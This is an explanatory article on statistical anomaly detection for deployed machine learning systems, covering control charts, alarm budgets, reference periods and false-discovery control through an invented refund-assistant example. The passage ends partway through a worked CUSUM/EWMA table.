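# Anomaly detection for deployed machine learning systems: control limits, confidence intervals, integrity constraints and learned detectors

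## What is monitored and what counts as an anomaly

Anomaly detection for deployed machine learning systems means monitoring a model's inputs and outputs for departures from normal behaviour. It grew out of ordinary software monitoring, in which engineers track whether a service is running, how fast it responds and how many errors it logs. Those measures still matter for machine learning systems, but they do not cover the content of a model's outputs.

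A conventional program that breaks tends to crash or log an error, but a learned model often does neither. If a model sets a refund at £400 when it should be £40, the surrounding software can accept it because both are valid numbers. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that these systems fail silently, through wrong decisions. It reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes the same problem from the operator's side, with the system staying available and returning technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse.

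*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) recounts the well-known case of Air Canada's customer service chatbot, which told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline had no such policy, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. The question was ordinary, the answer was fluent, and no component compared the chatbot's claims with the airline's rules.

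An operator could catch such errors quickly by comparing every answer with the correct one (the "label"). But labels often arrive late or cover only some of the cases, which is why monitoring has to fall back on proxy signals, meaning quantities that tend to move when quality moves, according to *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025). Some labels never arrive because the system's own action removes the evidence. Practitioners told Leest and colleagues that when a recommender hides an item, operators can't see how users would have responded to it. Similarly, a customer whom a chatbot wrongly refuses may give up without reporting the error.

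### Where the four kinds of monitor come from

The grouping of control limits, confidence intervals, integrity constraints and learned detectors comes from the Playbook that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes alongside its AI Risk Management Framework. Item 2.4 of the Playbook's *Measure* section covers systems in production, and one of its seven suggested actions is to monitor for anomalies with approaches "such as control limits, confidence intervals, integrity constraints and ML algorithms". NIST does not explain or compare the four approaches or indicate when to prefer one, and it covers what to do after an alert under a separate item. It is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards, so the wording may change.

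NIST introduces the four methods with "such as", so they are examples, and they overlap. A learned detector, for instance, produces a score, and someone must still decide how high is too high, which may well mean setting a control limit. Naveed and colleagues divide detection into nine techniques, including statistical tests, rule-based checks, trained classifiers and language models acting as judges. The NIST grouping is still usable because each approach bases "normal" on something different: the past variation of a number, a tolerable error rate, a written rule or a collection of examples.

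How well any of this works in practice is much less settled. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST publication of March 2026 also known as AI 800-4, drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on a review of 87 papers. They concluded that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still nascent. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

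- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operations (is the service consistent across its infrastructure?)
- human factors (are the outputs of high quality, and is the system transparent to people?)
- security
- compliance
- large-scale impacts on people

Anomaly detection, as used here, falls mostly under functionality. Rao and colleagues collected several closely related difficulties under that heading. Operators lack good sets of correct answers, and they struggle to set baselines and thresholds for action and to detect drift and falling performance. One workshop participant asked how to tell when a model has become stale. Others reported that it is often unclear what to measure and what to do when an anomaly appears.

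This evidence comes from practitioners' testimony and a reading of the literature up to June 2025, so it shows what people find hard but not how often any monitor succeeds. The review by Naveed and colleagues comes closer to measuring that. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine had evaluated monitoring in live production. The lack of evaluation is probably due in part to the mix of sources, since 39 of the 94 reviewed are tool websites, and the review left out methods supported only by a benchmark. More detectors have therefore been tested than these figures suggest. But an operator can learn little from a benchmark result about false alarms on a live service, and nine production evaluations provide only limited evidence about them.

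### An invented example: the refund assistant

In an invented example, a retailer uses an assistant built on a language model to answer customers' questions about refunds. The assistant handles 100,000 requests a day and normally escalates 2,000 of them (2%) to staff. Each day people grade 500 of its outputs and normally find 20 of them (4%) wrong.

If the graded outputs are a random sample, an error rate of 4% means about 4,000 wrong answers a day, of which the graders see 20. By contrast, the operator knows the escalation rate immediately and exactly, because it covers every request, but it is only a proxy for answer quality. More escalations might mean that the assistant is performing worse or that customers are asking harder questions.

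A signal is a number that a monitor computes and tracks, such as either of these rates. The reference period is the stretch of operation the operator uses to learn how the signal normally behaves.

With control limits, the operator would track the daily escalation rate and use the reference period to calculate how far it normally varies from 2%. A rate above or below that range would trigger an alarm.

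With confidence intervals, the operator would monitor the graded answers and use the grades so far to compute a plausible range for the true error rate. The operator would raise an alarm when the whole range was above the error rate the retailer would tolerate.

Integrity constraints are rules that valid cases must satisfy, or nearly always do, such as that a refund never exceeds the price the customer paid. Software would check each answer against these rules and raise an alarm or block the answer if it broke one.

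A learned detector is a second model that the operator trains to score how unusual a case is, or how likely it is to be faulty. Here it would score each request or answer, and a person would review those with high scores.

### Anomaly, failure and drift

Everyday speech runs these three words together, and a good deal of confusion about monitoring comes from doing the same.

An anomaly is an input, an output or a stretch of behaviour that departs from a stated reference. According to *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023), most reviews agree that the definition is vague and depends on the application. One definition it cites is an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". This doesn't specify what is normal, so the operator has to state the reference before a case can be judged anomalous or normal.

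A failure is a case in which the system does its job wrongly. Nothing in the definition of an anomaly requires one, and the two come apart in both directions, as the refund assistant shows:

| | The assistant answers correctly | The assistant answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The request resembles those of the reference period | Ordinary operation | A customer asks a routine question and the assistant confidently promises a refund that the policy excludes |
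| The request does not resemble them | The retailer opens in Portugal, and customers write in Portuguese and get the right answers | An upstream fault empties the currency field, and the assistant quotes the wrong amount |

The Portuguese customers are an anomaly, but nothing has failed. A monitor that flags them is working as designed, though the alarm is still a nuisance. The confident false promise is a failure that looks normal when the reference is past requests. It is anomalous when compared with the text of the refund policy, and a rule could catch it. The choice of reference therefore determines which failures a monitor can detect.

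Researchers disagree about whether monitors for neural networks should detect out-of-distribution inputs or incorrect predictions. Many detectors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should instead discard incorrect predictions wherever they occur, which it calls out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) takes the same position and notes that classifiers often get some of their training data wrong, even though that data is in-distribution by definition. Similarly, the refund assistant's 4% of wrong answers are part of its normal operation, so a monitor set from the reference period will accept them as normal.

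The practical reason to monitor unusual inputs anyway is that unusualness can be computed without labels, whereas correctness usually cannot. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, an algorithm that aims to flag changes in the data that make a model worse while ignoring harmless ones, without needing labels from the deployed system. Its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and the share of harmful changes it caught varied noticeably from run to run.

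Drift is a change over time, either in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The arrival of Portuguese customers is drift in the inputs. The relation changes if, for example, the retailer shortens its return window from 60 days to 30 and nobody updates the assistant. Customers send the same requests and the assistant gives the same answers, but many of those answers are now wrong. This second kind of drift, usually called concept drift, is not visible in the inputs or outputs taken separately. It was the least monitored property in the review by Naveed and colleagues, with two sources out of 94, perhaps because observing it directly requires fresh labels. Naveed and colleagues also warn that a change in the distribution of a model's predictions, though visible without labels, does not establish that performance has fallen.

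NIST uses the term "drift" more loosely. Its Playbook describes drift as the effect of a changing environment that leaves a system outside its original design assumptions, so the term already includes some of the harm.

### Odd cases, shifts and novel failures

Some cases are anomalous on their own. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls these point anomalies and gives as examples an illegal transaction and an image of a damaged product. Other cases are anomalous only in context. For example, a spike in a calm time series may reach a value that would be normal elsewhere. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) defines a collective anomaly as a set of observations that is anomalous as a whole even though each one is normal by itself.

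Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 requests a day and its escalation rate rises from 2% to 3%. Staff now receive 3,000 requests a day instead of 2,000. Each escalation may look reasonable, so inspecting individual requests would not reveal the problem, but the daily total would. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) explains that analysing the data at a higher level can turn a collective anomaly into a point anomaly. Here, the day's requests are reduced to one number, which can be anomalous by itself.

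However, failures often occur in a small part of the input space, where aggregate metrics do not show them, as *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* points out. Suppose 1% of the assistant's customers write in Portuguese, and the error rate among them jumps from 4% to 50%, so that about 500 of them get a wrong answer each day. The overall error rate rises only to about 4.5%. The graders, who see around five Portuguese conversations a day, find 22 wrong answers in total instead of 20, a difference smaller than the ordinary day-to-day variation.

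A failure mode is a distinct way in which the system goes wrong, and it is novel if nobody had described it when the operator built the monitor. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* uses "novelty" in a similarly strict sense, for events that are new and previously unknown. Making up refund policies is now a known failure mode of chatbots, so an operator can write a rule or collect examples for it, but nobody can write a rule for a failure that nobody has thought of. A novel failure mode can also occur on familiar inputs, so a monitor for strange requests can't be relied on to catch it.

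### How to measure a monitor

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases, or of normal time points, on which a monitor raises an alarm. The unit matters because a 1% rate on the assistant's individual requests means roughly a thousand false alarms a day, while a 1% rate on a once-daily check means three or four a year. The share of alarms that are genuine can't be calculated from the false-alarm rate alone, since it also depends on how common real problems are.

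For a signal that the operator checks repeatedly, it is often more convenient to use the average run length, which is the average number of observations until an alarm. It should be long when all is normal and short after a change. If each check raises an alarm with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average run length is 1/*p*. A daily check with a 1% chance of a false alarm therefore raises one every 100 days on average. If a fault then lifts the daily chance of an alarm to 25%, the average falls to four days. A limit that is harder to exceed lengthens both averages, so reducing false alarms also delays detection.

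Detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and the alarm. It includes any wait for the evidence, so if graders take three days to return their verdicts, the delay is the run length plus three days.

Researchers usually compare learned detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. For example, if two anomalous cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the anomalous case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an anomalous and a normal case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

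AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not help the operator choose a threshold, which is their main decision. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise far too many false alarms at the chosen threshold. AUROC also depends on what the testers counted as anomalous. Guérin and colleagues found that ranking monitors by how well they recognise out-of-distribution inputs does not identify the one that best detects errors.

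## Choosing signals, a reference period and an alarm budget

Before setting any threshold, an operator has to decide which signals to record, which stretch of past operation to treat as normal, and how many alarms the staff can investigate.

### What each signal costs and how late it arrives

For the refund assistant, the available signals might look like this:

| Signal | Examples | Cost | Delay |
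|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Message length, language, share of requests without an order number | Logging and storage | Seconds |
| Outputs | Escalation rate, average refund, share of refusals | Logging and storage | Seconds |
| Internal scores | The probability the model gave to its own words, or how closely the retrieved policy text matched the question | Low, if the model's supplier exposes them | Seconds |
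| Operational figures | Response time, error count, requests per minute | Almost none, since ordinary software monitoring records them | Seconds |
| Graded samples | Share of the 500 graded answers that are wrong | About 25 staff hours a day, at three minutes an answer | Hours or days |

Only the graded samples show directly whether an answer was right. Complaints and reversed refunds would be better evidence of harm, but they arrive weeks later and are hard to trace to a cause. Practitioners told Leest and colleagues that they struggle to tell whether a change in the model caused a change in business figures, because the model and its surroundings both keep changing and the effects are small.

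In six of the seven focus groups, teams tracked the model's predictions. Five groups tracked the inputs at prediction time, four tracked outcomes and three tracked operational figures. Operational figures can reveal problems with input data as well as server faults. One team noticed that its model was handling far fewer requests than usual and traced the drop to an input field that had arrived empty.

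It helps to monitor both inputs and outputs, because an input alarm does not show whether customers are affected and an output alarm does not show where the fault began. But monitoring many signals produces many false alarms. One team reduced them by acting only when several signals changed at the same time, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of the predictions.

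### Keeping signals by slice

A slice is a subset of the traffic, such as the requests in one language, from one customer group, or handled by one server pool or software version. Slicing can reveal a fault that the overall average dilutes, and it helps locate the cause. If wrong answers rise only on servers running Tuesday's release, the release is the likely cause. If they rise only among Portuguese customers, the operator would first check the translation or the Portuguese policy text.

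A change in every slice can also suggest an internal fault. One team in the study by Leest and colleagues saw predictions shift across its customer groups, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. The team took this as an early sign of an internal fault, which turned out to be an outage in a system that supplied the model. A national holiday, by contrast, would probably affect only one country.

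The software should attach the slice labels when it logs each request, because it may be impossible to determine later which server or version handled it. A day's random sample for grading contains only about five Portuguese conversations, too few to estimate their error rate. The operator can instead grade 50 Portuguese conversations and 450 others, but must then give the Portuguese ones only 1% of the weight, their share of the traffic, when calculating the overall error rate. Each slice also adds a signal that can raise false alarms.

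### Labels that the model's own decisions distort

Graded answers and recorded outcomes can mislead when the model influences which outcomes occur. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this using the example of a hospital model that predicts unplanned readmissions within 30 days. A clinician sees the prediction for a patient and decides whether to schedule a follow-up appointment.

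Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would return if nobody intervened. Clinicians see all 100 at follow-up appointments, which prevent half of the readmissions. The hospital records 30 readmissions, so the model appears to be right 30% of the time, although 60% of its predictions would have come true without the follow-up. More effective follow-up would lower the model's apparent accuracy further. The bias can also make the model look better than it is. The patients who get no follow-up are mostly those the model rated as low-risk, so its "no readmission" predictions look more reliable in that group than they would across all patients.

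Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden worsening of such a model in twelve settings. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was among the slowest to raise an alarm in some settings but the fastest when the whole population changed, partly because the recorded performance had already dropped when the model went into use.

One remedy is to randomise some treatment decisions with known probabilities. The monitor then weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment received, so a patient who had a one-in-four chance of receiving their treatment counts four times. Without randomisation, the hospital can estimate these probabilities from clinicians' past behaviour. This requires a study before monitoring begins and assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. It also assumes that every kind of patient had some chance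 of each treatment, which becomes less plausible as the model becomes more accurate. In the simulations, randomisation sped up detection when the fault concerned the treatment clinicians seldom chose, and slowed it otherwise.

The refund assistant's escalations bias the sample of answers that people grade. Suppose they grade only requests the assistant answers without escalating, and 3,920 of its 98,000 daily answers (4%) are wrong. An update then makes it escalate another 2,000 requests a day, half of which it would have answered wrongly. Wrong answers fall to 2,920 out of 96,000, or about 3%. The graded error rate has improved although the assistant answers no question better than before, and staff have twice as many escalations to handle. The operator should therefore read the error rate together with the escalation rate.

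The retailer could also send staff 200 requests a day, chosen at random from all requests, and compare their decisions with the answers the assistant would have given. This would add a tenth to the staff's workload. Some of the teams interviewed by Leest and colleagues kept similar control traffic, for which the model made predictions that nobody acted on. Others could not, because of regulation or the business risk of withholding an intervention.

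### How long the reference period should be

The reference period has to be long enough to establish a signal's usual level and spread. The spread is often harder to estimate. Its standard measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average, and control limits are commonly set three standard deviations above and below the average. If a signal's daily values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, it crosses one of these limits on 0.27% of days when nothing is wrong, or about once in 370 such days.

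An estimate of the standard deviation from 14 days of data is typically off by about 20%. If it is 20% too low, a limit set at 3 standard deviations actually lies at 2.4, and a false alarm occurs about every 61 days. With 100 days of data, the typical error is about 7%, and an estimate that is 7% too low gives a false alarm about every 190 days.

Research on industrial control charts supports similar conclusions. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) examines a chart that tracks the variance of small batches and recommends at least 100 reference batches. Using fewer makes very early false alarms more likely, and widening the control limits to prevent them weakens detection. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) adds that an operator's own reference sample may give an unacceptable false-alarm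 rate even when the average over all possible reference samples is acceptable. It suggests specifying what fraction of charts may fall below a minimum average run length.

Weekly cycles complicate the choice of reference period. Suppose the assistant escalates 2.1% of requests on weekdays and 1.75% at weekends, for an average of 2%. A fault that raises Sunday's rate to 2.1% would be hard to notice, because that rate is normal on a weekday. Comparing Sundays only with Sundays solves this, but collecting 100 Sundays takes almost two years. A faster method is to calculate an average for each day of the week, subtract it from that day's values and pool the differences. Twelve weeks then provide 84 differences for estimating the spread, if the spread is similar on all seven days. The period should consist of whole weeks so that no day is over-represented. It will still miss annual events such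 as the returns after Christmas, for which the operator needs last year's data or a calendar of expected exceptions.

A longer reference period also includes data from older software and different customers. After a new model version, the old data may no longer describe normal behaviour, and the operator may have to start with a short reference period and wide limits. A rolling reference period, such as the last 28 days, stays up to date, but it gradually includes data from any slow deterioration, which then counts as normal.

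*Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (2022) found in experiments with control charts that a larger reference sample reduced false alarms on later normal data but made the detection of real changes less precise. The reference samples consisted of the cases the network classified most confidently, so a larger sample probably included cases that were less typical.

### When the reference period already contains the fault

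If a fault was present throughout the reference period, the monitor treats the faulty level as normal and may raise its first alarm when somebody repairs the fault. A fault present for only part of the period tends to widen the limits.

Suppose the escalation rate is normally 2% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a clean reference period gives an upper limit of 2.3%. If a fault raised the rate to 3% on seven of the 28 reference days, the average becomes 2.25%, the standard deviation rises to about 0.45 points, and the upper limit moves to about 3.6%. If the same fault returns, the rate will go back to 3% without raising an alarm.

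One defence is to use statistics that a minority of bad days cannot change much. In this example, the operator could replace the average with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48 to put it on the same scale as a standard deviation. The upper limit would then be about 2.5%, and the fault would raise an alarm when it returned.

*Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts* (Alakent and Mutlu, 2018) compared ordinary and robust estimates on simulated reference data in which about 20% of the observations came from a disturbed process. When the disturbed observations had four times the normal standard deviation and were scattered through the data, the average squared error was about 0.66 for the ordinary estimate and 0.17 for the median-based one. The ordinary estimate was better when the data were clean. When the disturbance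 affected whole batches, as a bad day might affect every hour of data, robust estimates within each batch did not help, and a robust average across batches was needed.

These statistics reduce the damage but do not remove it. *Phase I Analysis of High-Dimensional Processes in the Presence of Outliers* (2021) tested a chart designed for contaminated reference data and found that it still detected fewer shifts as the contaminated share rose from 10% to 30%. It is therefore worth testing the reference period for a shift before setting limits from it. The charts in *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) are designed for this test. The operator should also check the period against incident logs and graded samples.

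Contamination affects learned detectors in much the same way. The operator can compare a new request's score with those of reference requests believed to be normal. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analysed a method that does this with the following quantity:

*p* = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new one) / (1 + number of reference scores)

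An alarm at *p* ≤ 1% has a false-alarm rate of at most 1% if the reference contains no faults. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reference requests are unnoticed faults with the ten highest scores. A new fault that scores above all 990 normal requests but below those ten has *p* = 11/1,001, or 1.1%, so the detector misses it. Bashari and colleagues found in nine datasets that contamination lowered both the false-alarm rate and the number of outliers caught. Both can rise instead if the faults in the reference score lower than normal cases.

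Deleting every suspicious reference case also removes some that are merely unusual, which makes false alarms more frequent. If the operator deletes the ten highest scores from 1,000 clean ones, for example, the false-alarm rate almost doubles, from 1% to about 1.9%. Bashari and colleagues instead recommend having people label a limited number of the highest-scoring cases, such as 50, and removing only the confirmed outliers. In their experiments, this caught more outliers without raising the false-alarm rate above the intended level.

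### How rare failures limit the alarm budget

The alarm budget is the number of alarms that staff can investigate in a given time. When failures are rare, staying within this budget usually requires a much lower false-alarm rate than people expect.

Suppose that 10 of the assistant's 100,000 daily requests are attempts to trick it into paying a refund that the retailer does not owe. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests. It therefore raises 9.5 true alarms a day on average and about 1,000 false ones (1% of 99,990), so the precision of its alarms is about 0.94%. In general, if *b* is the share of bad requests, *d* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

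precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

For half the alarms to be real, there can be only 9.5 false ones a day, a false-alarm rate of about 0.0095%, which is roughly a hundred times lower than before. Catching all ten bad requests instead of 9.5 would make little difference, because precision at the original false-alarm rate would still be under 1%.

This argument comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor, and expected that a security officer who kept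 getting false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms. He assumed the figures and conjectured the officer's reaction, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event. A journal version appeared as *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection* (2000).

An operator can set the maximum false-alarm rate according to how many alerts the available staff can review. If the retailer's staff can review 50 flagged requests a day, at most about 40 can be false, so the false-alarm rate must not exceed 0.04%. Precision would then be 19% if the detector still caught 95% of the bad requests, but a stricter threshold will catch fewer.

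Rates this low are also hard to verify. With the method that Bashari and colleagues analysed, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of reference cases, so a false-alarm rate of 0.0095% requires more than 10,000 reference cases.

Adding a second check can take fewer resources than making the first one very strict. If another detector with the same error rates examined only the flagged requests, and its mistakes were independent, nine true alarms and ten false ones would remain. Precision would rise from under 1% to about 47%. Two detectors seldom make independent mistakes, though, because a strange but harmless request is likely to trigger both. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies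 for deciding when to respond.

### Many monitors at once

False alarms also accumulate across signals. Monitoring ten signals on each of 20 slices gives 200 signals. If each has a daily false-alarm rate of 0.27%, the operator can expect 0.54 false alarms a day, or about one every two days. If the signals are independent, 42% of normal days will have at least one. Related signals tend to have false alarms on the same days, so fewer days have one, but the average number of false alarms per day stays the same.

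A simple remedy is to set stricter limits for each signal by dividing the total number of false alarms the operator will accept by 200. This works whether or not the signals are independent. The price is slower detection, as the following figures show for a fault that shifts one normally distributed signal by three standard deviations:

| False alarms from all 200 signals | Daily false-alarm rate per signal | Limit, in standard deviations | Chance of catching the fault on a given day | Average time to detection |
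|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 2 days | 0.27% | 3.0 | 50% | 2 days |
| One every 30 days | 0.017% | 3.8 | 22% | 4.5 days |
| One every 370 days | 0.00135% | 4.35 | 9% | 11 days |

A one-day fault would go undetected half the time under the loosest limit and nine times out of ten under the strictest.

The other remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Setting an average run length for each signal instead controls the number of false alarms, as Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. An operator may accept two false alarms alongside 18 real ones, but not two with no real ones.

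The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the standard way to control the false discovery rate. Each day the operator calculates a p-value for every signal, which is the probability of a value at least as extreme as the one observed if the signal is behaving normally, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the false discovery rate at 10% across 200 signals, the operator compares the smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.05%, the second with 0.1%, the third with 0.15% and so on. The operator then finds the last p-value in the ranking that is at or below its threshold, and raises an alarm for that signal and all those ranked before it.

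The bound therefore loosens when many signals look abnormal at once. If a fault shifts 20 of the 200 signals by three standard deviations, the procedure typically catches about 12 of them and adds one false alarm. Applying the 0.05% bound to every signal would catch about six. A fault in a single signal remains easy to miss, because the procedure is then usually no more sensitive than that fixed bound.

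The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when monitoring continues indefinitely. If no signal ever changes, the first alarm must be false, so someone who waits for it before acting has a false discovery rate of 100%, however long the wait. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that this applies to any procedure with a finite average run length. Halme and Koivunen describe procedures that control the rate indefinitely by raising their thresholds over time, but these can be very slow to detect a fault that starts late.

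As a compromise, Dandapanthula and Ramdas set the error limit according to how long monitoring is expected to last. An operator who accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over an expected 100 days would set a limit of 0.1% per day. If nothing changes, the first false alarm then comes after at least 1,000 days on average. They also note that methods that detect a change without identifying which signals changed can raise an alarm sooner, because they can combine weak evidence from many signals.

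Rare faults cause a different problem for methods that control the false discovery rate over a long series of checks. Many of these methods use up part of a budget with each check and regain some with each alarm. In *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) explain that during a long quiet period the p-value required for an alarm shrinks towards zero, until the method can no longer detect anything. They give older decisions less weight, which keeps the required p-value above a fixed minimum. In simulations, the modified methods still caught rare anomalies that the originals missed, but a larger share of their alarms were false.

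Rebjock and colleagues also compared the modified methods with a simple fixed threshold and found that both gave a similar trade-off between precision and the share of anomalies caught. The practical advantage of the modified methods is that the operator can choose a target precision in advance, without labels. Meeting that target requires accurate p-values, however, and on real server data with a crude forecasting model, the methods met the ordinary false discovery target only approximately.

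## Setting control limits on rates and averages

A control chart plots a signal over time alongside its control limits. According to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025), Walter Shewhart drew the first one in 1924 for an AT&T production facility. He distinguished common causes of variation, which are always present in a stable process, from special causes, which are specific events that can be found and removed. The limits mark how far common causes normally move the signal. Operators leave the process alone while the points stay within the limits and look for a special cause when a point falls outside them.

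### A Shewhart chart for the escalation rate

With a rate, the simplest model of common causes needs no measurement of the spread. If each of *n* requests has the same chance *p* of being escalated, independently of the others, the day's escalation rate has a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For the refund assistant, *p* is 2% and *n* is 100,000, so the standard deviation is 0.044 percentage points. Limits three standard deviations from the average are 1.87% and 2.13%, or 1,867 and 2,133 escalations a day. If this binomial model is right, the chart raises a false alarm about once every 370 days.

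The lower limit matters as much as the upper one. A fall to 1.5% means fewer questions for the staff, but it may also mean that the assistant has begun to answer questions it should pass on.

Averages work the same way, except that the operator has to measure the spread of the individual values. Suppose the assistant approves 10,000 refunds a day, with an average of £40 and a standard deviation of £50. The daily average then has a standard deviation of £50/√10,000, or £0.50, and the limits are £38.50 and £41.50. If a misplaced decimal point turned some £40 refunds into £400, about 42 errors would move the day's average to the upper limit.

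### Why these limits fail on a busy service

The binomial model treats the requests as 100,000 separate tosses of the same coin, but real requests share causes. A late delivery or a confusing promotion brings in hundreds of customers with the same problem on the same day, so the underlying rate changes. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion.

Suppose the underlying rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, even when nothing is wrong. The variances of the two sources of variation add, so the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(0.044² + 0.1²), or 0.109 points. The limits at 1.87% and 2.13% are then only 1.2 standard deviations from the average. False alarms occur on about 22% of normal days, or one every four or five days instead of one a year.

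The error grows with traffic. More requests reduce the binomial variation but leave the day-to-day variation as it was:

| Requests a day | Binomial standard deviation, in points | Three-sigma limits | Normal days with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.67% and 3.33% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 1.58% and 2.42% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.044 | 1.87% and 2.13% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 1.96% and 2.04% | 68% |

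A team that tests its chart on a small pilot may therefore see nothing wrong until the full service starts.

The remedy is to include the between-day variation in the limits. The operator calculates the variance of the daily rates in the reference period, after removing any weekly cycle, and subtracts the binomial variance. In the example, 0.0120 − 0.0020 leaves 0.0100, whose square root is the between-day standard deviation of 0.1 points. Writing *τ* for this number, the standard deviation for a day with *n* requests is

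√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *τ*²)

The limits move to 1.67% and 2.33%, and the chart returns to about one false alarm a year if the daily rates are roughly normally distributed. If traffic hardly varies, the operator can skip the subtraction and use the standard deviation of the daily rates.

The wider limits miss smaller faults. A fault now has to add about 330 escalations a day to reach the upper limit, compared with 133 before. If promotions and delivery delays explain some of the variation between days, the operator can regain some sensitivity by predicting each day's rate with a simple forecast and charting the difference between the actual and predicted rates. A forecast that halved the between-day standard deviation would narrow the limits to 1.80% and 2.20%.

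The operator can easily check for overdispersion before the chart goes live by testing the limits on two weeks of normal days that were not used to set them. The binomial limits would raise about three alarms in that time, whereas correct limits would usually raise none.

### Catching small, lasting changes

Shewhart's chart tests each day's value separately, so it is slow to detect a small change that persists. If a fault raises the escalation rate by one standard deviation, from 2% to 2.11%, the chance of crossing the upper limit on any given day is only 2.3%, so the alarm takes 44 days on average.

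A control chart can detect small shifts sooner if it checks for patterns as well as single points. The Western Electric rules of 1958, which Chang and Ghafariasl list, also raise an alarm when two of three consecutive points lie beyond two standard deviations, four of five lie beyond one, or eight in a row fall on the same side of the average. With all these rules in use, the chart detects a shift of one standard deviation in about nine days, but the average time between false alarms falls from 370 days to about 92.

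The cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) achieves almost the same speed with far fewer false alarms. It first converts each day's rate into *y*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. It then keeps two running sums:

*C*⁺ today = max(0, *C*⁺ yesterday + *y* − *k*)

*C*⁻ today = max(0, *C*⁻ yesterday − *y* − *k*)

Both sums start at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* lowers the sums on ordinary days so that random variation doesn't accumulate. The open textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting *k* to half the shift the operator wants to detect quickly, which gives *k* = 0.5 for a one-sigma shift. According to SAS's software documentation, designers can choose *h* and *k* from tables to obtain the average run lengths they want.

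The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) smooths the signal instead:

*z* today = *λx* + (1 − *λ*) × *z* yesterday

Here *x* is the day's rate and *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1. With *λ* = 0.1, today's rate counts for 10%, yesterday's for 9%, the day before's for 8.1% and so on. A weight of 1 gives Shewhart's chart. If the daily rates are independent with standard deviation *σ*, the smoothed value after *t* days has a standard deviation of

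*σ*√(*λ*/(2 − *λ*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)^(2*t*)))

The last factor soon approaches 1, so for *λ* = 0.1 the standard deviation settles at 0.23*σ*, or 0.025 percentage points for the assistant. Setting the limits 2.81 of these standard deviations from the average puts them at 1.93% and 2.07%.

The next table shows both charts during an invented fault that begins on day 3 and raises the escalation rate to about 2.15%. The calculation uses *σ* = 0.11 percentage points, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 and *λ* = 0.1, with the EWMA starting at 2%.

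| Day | Escalation rate | *y* | *C*⁺ | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98% | −0.2 | 0 | 2.00% |
| 2 | 2.06% | 0.5 | 0 | 2.00% |
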